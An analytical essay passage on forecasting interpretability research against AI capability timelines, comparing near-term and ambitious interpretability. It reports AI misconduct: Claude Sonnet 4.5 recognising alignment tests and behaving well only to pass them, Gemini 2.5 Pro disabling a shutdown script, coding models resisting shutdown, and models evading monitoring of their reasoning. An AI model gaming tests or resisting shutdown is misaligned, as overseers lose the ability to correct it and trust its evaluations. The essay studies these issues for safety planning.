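The last correction is to allow for the chance that nobody ever completes the step. A slip ratio can't account for this, because an abandoned project has no finishing time. In Kahneman's story about the textbook, about 40% of similar teams had never finished. If there is a 50% chance that the lie detector is impossible, the chance of having it within eight years is 25%. That chance never rises above 50%, however long the laboratory waits, so the laboratory can no longer name a date by which it is 80% sure of success.

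Forecasters should avoid counting the same failure twice. A project that is late but still running belongs among the slip ratios, as a minimum value, while one that its sponsors abandoned because the idea didn't work counts towards the chance of never finishing.

### Why long chains fail

If a roadmap has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of success once the previous one is complete, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The roadmap will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed. To have an 80% chance of completing all five, researchers would need about a 96% chance at each step.

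Steps that need several inputs are also likely to start late. Before the laboratory can test its lie detector properly, it might need a way to read the model's internal activity, a set of models that are known to lie, and permission to use a leading model. If each has an independent 50% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three will be is only 12.5%. Getting one input early doesn't help, because proper testing can't start until the last one is ready.

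The test can start late even when every input has a reasonable forecast, because it has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose three inputs have the same planned time, and each has a median slip ratio of 2 and a spread of 0.6. The slowest of the three then has a median slip ratio of about 3.3. A planner who looked at each input separately would expect the test to start much too early.

These figures for the inputs assume that they are late for unrelated reasons. If a single shortage of computing power would delay all three, they will tend to be late or on time together, and the chance that all are on time could be as high as 50%. The 33% for the five-step chain doesn't depend on this assumption, because each 80% is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did.

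### The race against the capability date

A corrected date still has to be compared with the capability date, which is also uncertain. Suppose the median capability date is four years away and its spread is 0.7, which gives it about a two-thirds chance of falling between two and eight years from now. Anthropic thinks the capability date could be as early as the first months of 2027.

If both times are log-normal and independent, the chance that the technique comes first is

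Φ( ln(*C*/*T*) / √(*a*² + *b*²) ),

where *T* is the median time to finish the technique, *C* is the median time to the capability date, *a* and *b* are their spreads, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For the lie detector, *T* is 8 and *C* is 4. The logarithm of 4/8 is −0.69, the combined spread is √(0.36 + 0.49), or 0.92, and the result is Φ(−0.75), or 23%. Multiplying by an even chance that the technique can work at all gives 11%.

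The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Chance of being first if the technique can work | With an even chance that it can work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 11% |
| Median slip ratio of 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Median slip ratio of 3 | 12% | 6% |
| Planned time of one year | 77% | 39% |
| Median capability date in two years | 7% | 3% |
| Median capability date in eight years | 50% | 25% |
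| Both spreads half as large | 7% | 3% |
| Both spreads twice as large | 35% | 18% |

The laboratory can improve its chances most by choosing a technique closer to completion. A one-year plan has a 77% chance of winning, even if it takes twice as long as planned. Uncertainty also helps a technique that is likely to lose, because such a technique can win only if something unusual happens. If the laboratory became more certain of both medians without changing them, it would have to lower its estimate from 23%.

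The independence assumption is probably wrong. If AI speeds up all research, the technique will tend to be ready early when the capability date is also early, so being early helps less. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times lowers the chance of winning from 23% to 15%. If safety and capability teams instead compete for the same staff and computing power, the correlation could be negative, because one would speed up at the other's expense. At −0.5, the chance rises from 23% to 27%.

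Developers can also influence the capability date. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can change "the order in which things are built". If developers held back the most dangerous capabilities long enough to move the median from four years to six, the technique would come first 38% of the time. Cutting the median slip ratio from 2 to 1.5 instead would raise the chance only to 33%.

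### Payment at the end or along the way

Two hypothetical research programmes have the same five steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the previous one succeeds. Both are worth 100 if all five steps succeed. The first is worth nothing until the last step is complete, while the second is worth 20 for each step completed.

| Step | Chance of reaching it | Value in the first programme | Value in the second programme |
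|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 64% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 51% | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 41% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 33% | 100 | 20 |
| Expected total | | 33 | 54 |

The second programme is worth 64% more on average, although its researchers are no more likely to finish. The Human Genome Project resembled the second programme, because scientists could use its unfinished data straight away. A deadline widens the difference in value, because researchers are more likely to finish the early steps in time than the last one.

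With these probabilities, the first programme is still the better choice if its last step is worth more than about 164. A technique that reliably prevented a catastrophe might be worth far more than that. But supporters of almost any long shot can justify it by claiming an enormous payoff, so they should also have to estimate its chance of success and compare it with other long shots aimed at the same catastrophe.

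The value of the last step also depends on what people would do without the technique. With no substitute, the step would add 100 units of value if it succeeded, and its expected value would be 33. If a cheaper safeguard could provide 60 of those units, the step would add only 40, and its expected value would fall to 13. Much of the disagreement about interpretability is about how long cheaper safeguards will keep working.

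It also helps if the sponsor can stop early at little cost. Suppose each step costs 10. A sponsor who commits to all five steps spends 50 for an expected gain of 33, a clear loss. Stopping at the first failure cuts average spending to 34, so the sponsor roughly breaks even. Stopping saves most when the step most likely to fail comes first. If four steps were certain to succeed and one had a 33% chance, the sponsor would spend about 23 on average by starting with the doubtful step, but always 50 if that step had to come last. In safety roadmaps the most doubtful steps usually come last, and researchers often can't attempt them earlier because those steps depend on the others.

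Funding a long shot and relying on it are separate decisions. A foundation might sensibly fund ten projects that each have an 11% chance of success. But if a company released a dangerous model because it expected a particular one of those projects to be ready, there would be an 89% chance that the project gave it no protection.

### The case for working on near-term problems

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues explain why the Google DeepMind interpretability team moved away from full reverse-engineering. They want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they particularly value results in the next two to five because they see a significant chance that advanced AI will arrive in that time. They would want quick feedback even if advanced AI were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps and researchers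 move faster when they can check their results. They compare basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark".

Their alternative is to pick an intermediate goal that matters for safety and then find a "proxy task" that tracks the goal and can be measured on today's models. In their main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

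Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user. Subtracting that difference from the model's activity during the tests made it less likely to treat them as tests, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction itself may have introduced some of the misalignment, though they doubt it. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this single subtraction.

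The team also drew on its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity. The figures improved, but the team thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether the method was leading to a full explanation, and much more from trying to use the autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post, Nanda said the autoencoders had proved good at suggesting unexpected explanations but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to find. So research aimed at full understanding produced something useful on the way, though not what the team had hoped for.

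Nanda, Smith and colleagues give several reasons to think near-complete reverse-engineering is still far off. Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show clearly what the disabled part did. Models that take many actions and use tools are also harder to explain than models that give a single answer. The researchers call ambitious work "one bet among several" and don't say it should stop, but they argue that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

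### Will interpretability reliably find deception?

Many people support ambitious interpretability because they think it is the best way to catch a deceptive AI. They argue that a clever enough system could tell its inspectors whatever they wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal activity. Nanda used to accept this argument but now thinks it is unfair, because people who make it hold behavioural tests to a standard of near-certainty that interpretability can't meet either.

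His reasons would apply even to a model that wasn't trying to hide anything. The tools have errors that researchers don't know how to remove, and an explanation that covers most of a model can miss the part that matters. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. He admits that he is not very sure of this forecast about future research, and says he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

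Nanda believes the most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of their podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In the interview, Nanda praises probes as a "really boring" technique that works and calls for a portfolio of different methods. These methods would not have to work on a superintelligence to be worthwhile. If they made the first dangerous systems safer, people might be able to trust those systems to help check the next ones.

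A portfolio can work well if its methods fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each miss 20% of deceptive models, only 4% get past both. But if the same models fool both checks, 20% still get through. Interpretability could be a valuable second check even if it were no more accurate than behavioural tests, because it uses different evidence. Five behavioural tests may be little better than one if a model can recognise them all as tests.

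Nanda argues convincingly against any plan that treats interpretability as proof of safety. His argument is a weaker reason to give up on full understanding, because a more complete explanation could reduce the error he describes. He has shown that present tools fall short, but whether future tools must too is a matter of judgement.

### The case for still aiming at full understanding

Four days after the Google DeepMind post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in a personal capacity with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares understanding a model's mechanisms to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers watch what their code is doing. Programmers who don't have one print a few values at a time and may need many experiments to find a mistake, while those who do may quickly see that several of their assumptions were wrong. Understanding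 the mechanisms would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

Gao's other argument is about how long safety methods last. Future AI will probably be very different from today's models, and researchers who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will fail. Gao writes that many pragmatic methods "will definitely break at some point", and that their users are hoping they will last long enough. If so, these methods are poor substitutes for full understanding, which makes achieving it more valuable.

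Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious work has no milestones. One test is to replace a model's internal activity with what the researchers' explanations predict and check whether the model still performs as well. Another is to disable everything outside the circuit (a group of connected parts) that supposedly produces a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. Gao treats this as room for improvement and suggests starting with weaker tests and gradually making them stricter.

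Researchers have made progress on those tests. In 2022 they explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen "attention heads", each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 in all. By late 2025 Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models designed to be simple inside, so they had not shown that the method worked on existing ones. Their next milestone was to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, which could help researchers learn to build an interpretable GPT-2.

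These milestones measure understanding, whereas Nanda, Smith and colleagues want to judge ambitious work by whether it helps people do something. Their test is better for deciding what to rely on, because a developer needs to catch misbehaviour. Gao's milestones are fairer to a programme that becomes useful only at the end, because any practical test would make it look like a failure until it was nearly complete. But researchers could spend years improving their scores on these milestones without getting closer to anything useful, as the Google DeepMind team believes it did in 2024.

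Commenters on Gao's post raised a more basic objection, that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. One objector saw little reason to keep calling the work ambitious if supporters settle for answers that are only more robust. Another commenter defended it, arguing that developers who use a simple signal of misbehaviour to improve a model give it an incentive to hide the signal, while a full understanding might let them find the cause and correct it directly.

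That second commenter thought research should count as promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Using the same spreads as before, a plan with a median of ten years and no slip has about a 16% chance of finishing before powerful AI arrives, if the median arrival date is four years away. With a slip ratio of 2, the chance is 4%. For people who expect powerful AI in 20 years, the chances are 77% and 50%, so two researchers could agree about the science and still disagree about whether to attempt the research.

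The researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection in a comment on Nanda, Smith and colleagues' post. He doubts that people can plan important discoveries by asking what each will be good for. He gives the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world and might never have developed those theories if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Both claims may be true, since a few discoveries can matter more than many small advances. But Newton and Darwin succeeded, and people rarely remember the researchers who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing.

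Nanda, Smith and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and say their team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they expect researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable. Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks researchers should make big bets. Neither side wants everyone to do the same thing, and they disagree mostly about how many people should work on the big bets.

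### How should new evidence change the odds?

Cammarata's finding that most individual neurons may be readable is the best recent news for the ambitious side. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found their neurons broadly readable at every size. If the same holds for language models, researchers could study a model's neurons directly, without first using a second model, such as an autoencoder, to untangle them. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, says "I believe we can" about having the tools ready before developers widely deploy superintelligence.

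Others are less impressed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda said it was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that it is not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

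A reader convinced by the result can include it in the race calculation. If it raises the chance that full understanding is possible from 50% to 75%, a four-year plan's chance of success rises from 11% to 17%. If it also cuts the median slip ratio from 2 to 1.5, the plan's chance of success rises to 25%. That improvement would be a good reason to fund more ambitious research, but a developer relying on the plan would still have a 75% chance of being unprotected. Four years is also a generous assumption, since researchers on neither side have promised full understanding that soon.

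At present, most interpretability researchers should probably work on problems with near-term uses, while a substantial minority continue to aim for full understanding. The near-term work is more likely to be ready in time, but Gao is right that some of it won't last. Lindsey, explaining Anthropic's similar change of direction, notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As easier methods weaken, a deeper one becomes more valuable, but the need for something that works within months also grows.

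### Fixing the test in advance

A team that bets on a distant step should write down beforehand what would count as success. For the lie detector, that means naming the model, the share of lies the detector must catch, how many honest answers it may wrongly flag, and who will run the test. Otherwise the team can choose an easier standard once it sees the results.

Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 for attacking its own safeguards, and measured itself against outsiders' contests that ran from April to September. This was useful because the company could not have picked a score it was sure to beat.

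Teams also need to ask whether passing the test would mean that the technique works. Nanda, Smith and colleagues suggest imagining a success and asking whether it would change anyone's mind about the larger goal. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test built from such statements and still miss a model that lied strategically. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% was similarly misleading. A good plan would therefore list the results that should make people suspicious, including some that look like complete success.

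Researchers should try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the Google DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two instructions had confused it. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. More elaborate tools would have taken more work and perhaps added nothing. The finding may not apply to every model, because a later study by the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

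### Deciding when to stop

Delay alone shows only slowly that an idea doesn't work. Suppose again that the lie detector has an even chance of being able to work and, if it can, a median completion time of eight years. If it isn't finished at the planned date of four years, the chance that it can work has fallen only from 50% to 47%. If it still isn't finished, the chance is 33% after eight years and 11% after 16, so a team could honestly ask for one more year many times in a row.

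A good intermediate test gives an answer much sooner than waiting does. Suppose that, after two years, a technique that can work would pass the test 80% of the time and one that can't would pass 20% of the time. A failure would then lower the chance that the technique can work from 50% to 20%, a larger drop than eight years of waiting would produce. The sponsor should decide in advance how to respond to a failure, because after two years the team will have work to defend.

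The Google DeepMind team aims to explore for only two weeks, then asks, ideally with someone from outside the project, whether the work has produced anything researchers can test. Nanda wants a process that helps researchers "fail fast", since most directions don't work out. If a team wants to continue without a result, the advice is to set another time limit and extend only once. If an approach fails, the team can spend the next two weeks on a different approach to the same problem.

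A two-week limit would be too short for some research. A project supervised by Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent a month or two exploring what makes a model behave like an assistant, without a precise goal. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to that role, and only then worked out how to test its uses. The Google DeepMind team attributes such successes partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. It also accepts that work such as designing new kinds of models needs longer limits.

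Sponsors should schedule each decision just after an informative test. The US government instead cancelled its mirror fusion programme just as the new machine was ready to run. If money might run out, a smaller experiment that researchers can finish is usually worth more than a large one that never runs. Sponsors can also keep a few people working on an idea after cutting its budget, which makes it cheaper to resume if new evidence appears.

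### Trying several methods and planning for failure

Pursuing several methods improves the odds that at least one will be ready in time, but by less than if the methods were fully independent. One lie-detection method has an 11% chance of being ready in time. With three such methods, the chance that at least one is ready is about 26% if their delays are unrelated and each has a separate 50% chance of working. Full independence would give 30%, but all three face the same capability date, and if it comes early, they will probably all be late. If they also rest on the same scientific idea, so that either all can work or none can, the chance is about 20%.

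Those figures assume that each method gets as much money and staff as the single one did. If the laboratory divides the same resources among three methods and each takes 50% longer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14%, slightly better than the 11% for a single method. If each takes twice as long, the chance falls to 8%, and the laboratory would do better to concentrate on one. Small teams are therefore best for early research, where adding people may not speed up the work much. Once a method has passed a demanding test, it makes sense to shift more resources to it.

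A plan also needs a fallback in case every method is late. Developers could postpone a release, limit what the model has access to, or require a person to approve its most important actions. These restrictions cost money and make the model less useful, but they don't require anyone to understand its reasoning. Developers still have to test them, since a capable model might find ways around access limits, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them carefully.

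A developer needs to start preparing a fallback earlier than most people would guess from the median capability date. If the median is four years away and the spread is 0.7, there is a 10% chance that the capability arrives within about 1.6 years. If the fallback takes a year to prepare and the developer will accept at most a 10% risk that the capability arrives first, work has to start within about seven months. If preparation might take 60% longer than planned, work has to start now.

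The fallback should not fail for the same reason as the main plan. If a laboratory can't tell whether its model is lying, it can't safely fall back on asking the model to report its own misconduct. Reading the model's written reasoning is a better fallback, but models are increasingly able to solve problems without writing their reasoning down. The laboratory should therefore recheck the fallback on each new model, and decide in advance who has the authority to postpone a release if both the main plan and the fallback fail.
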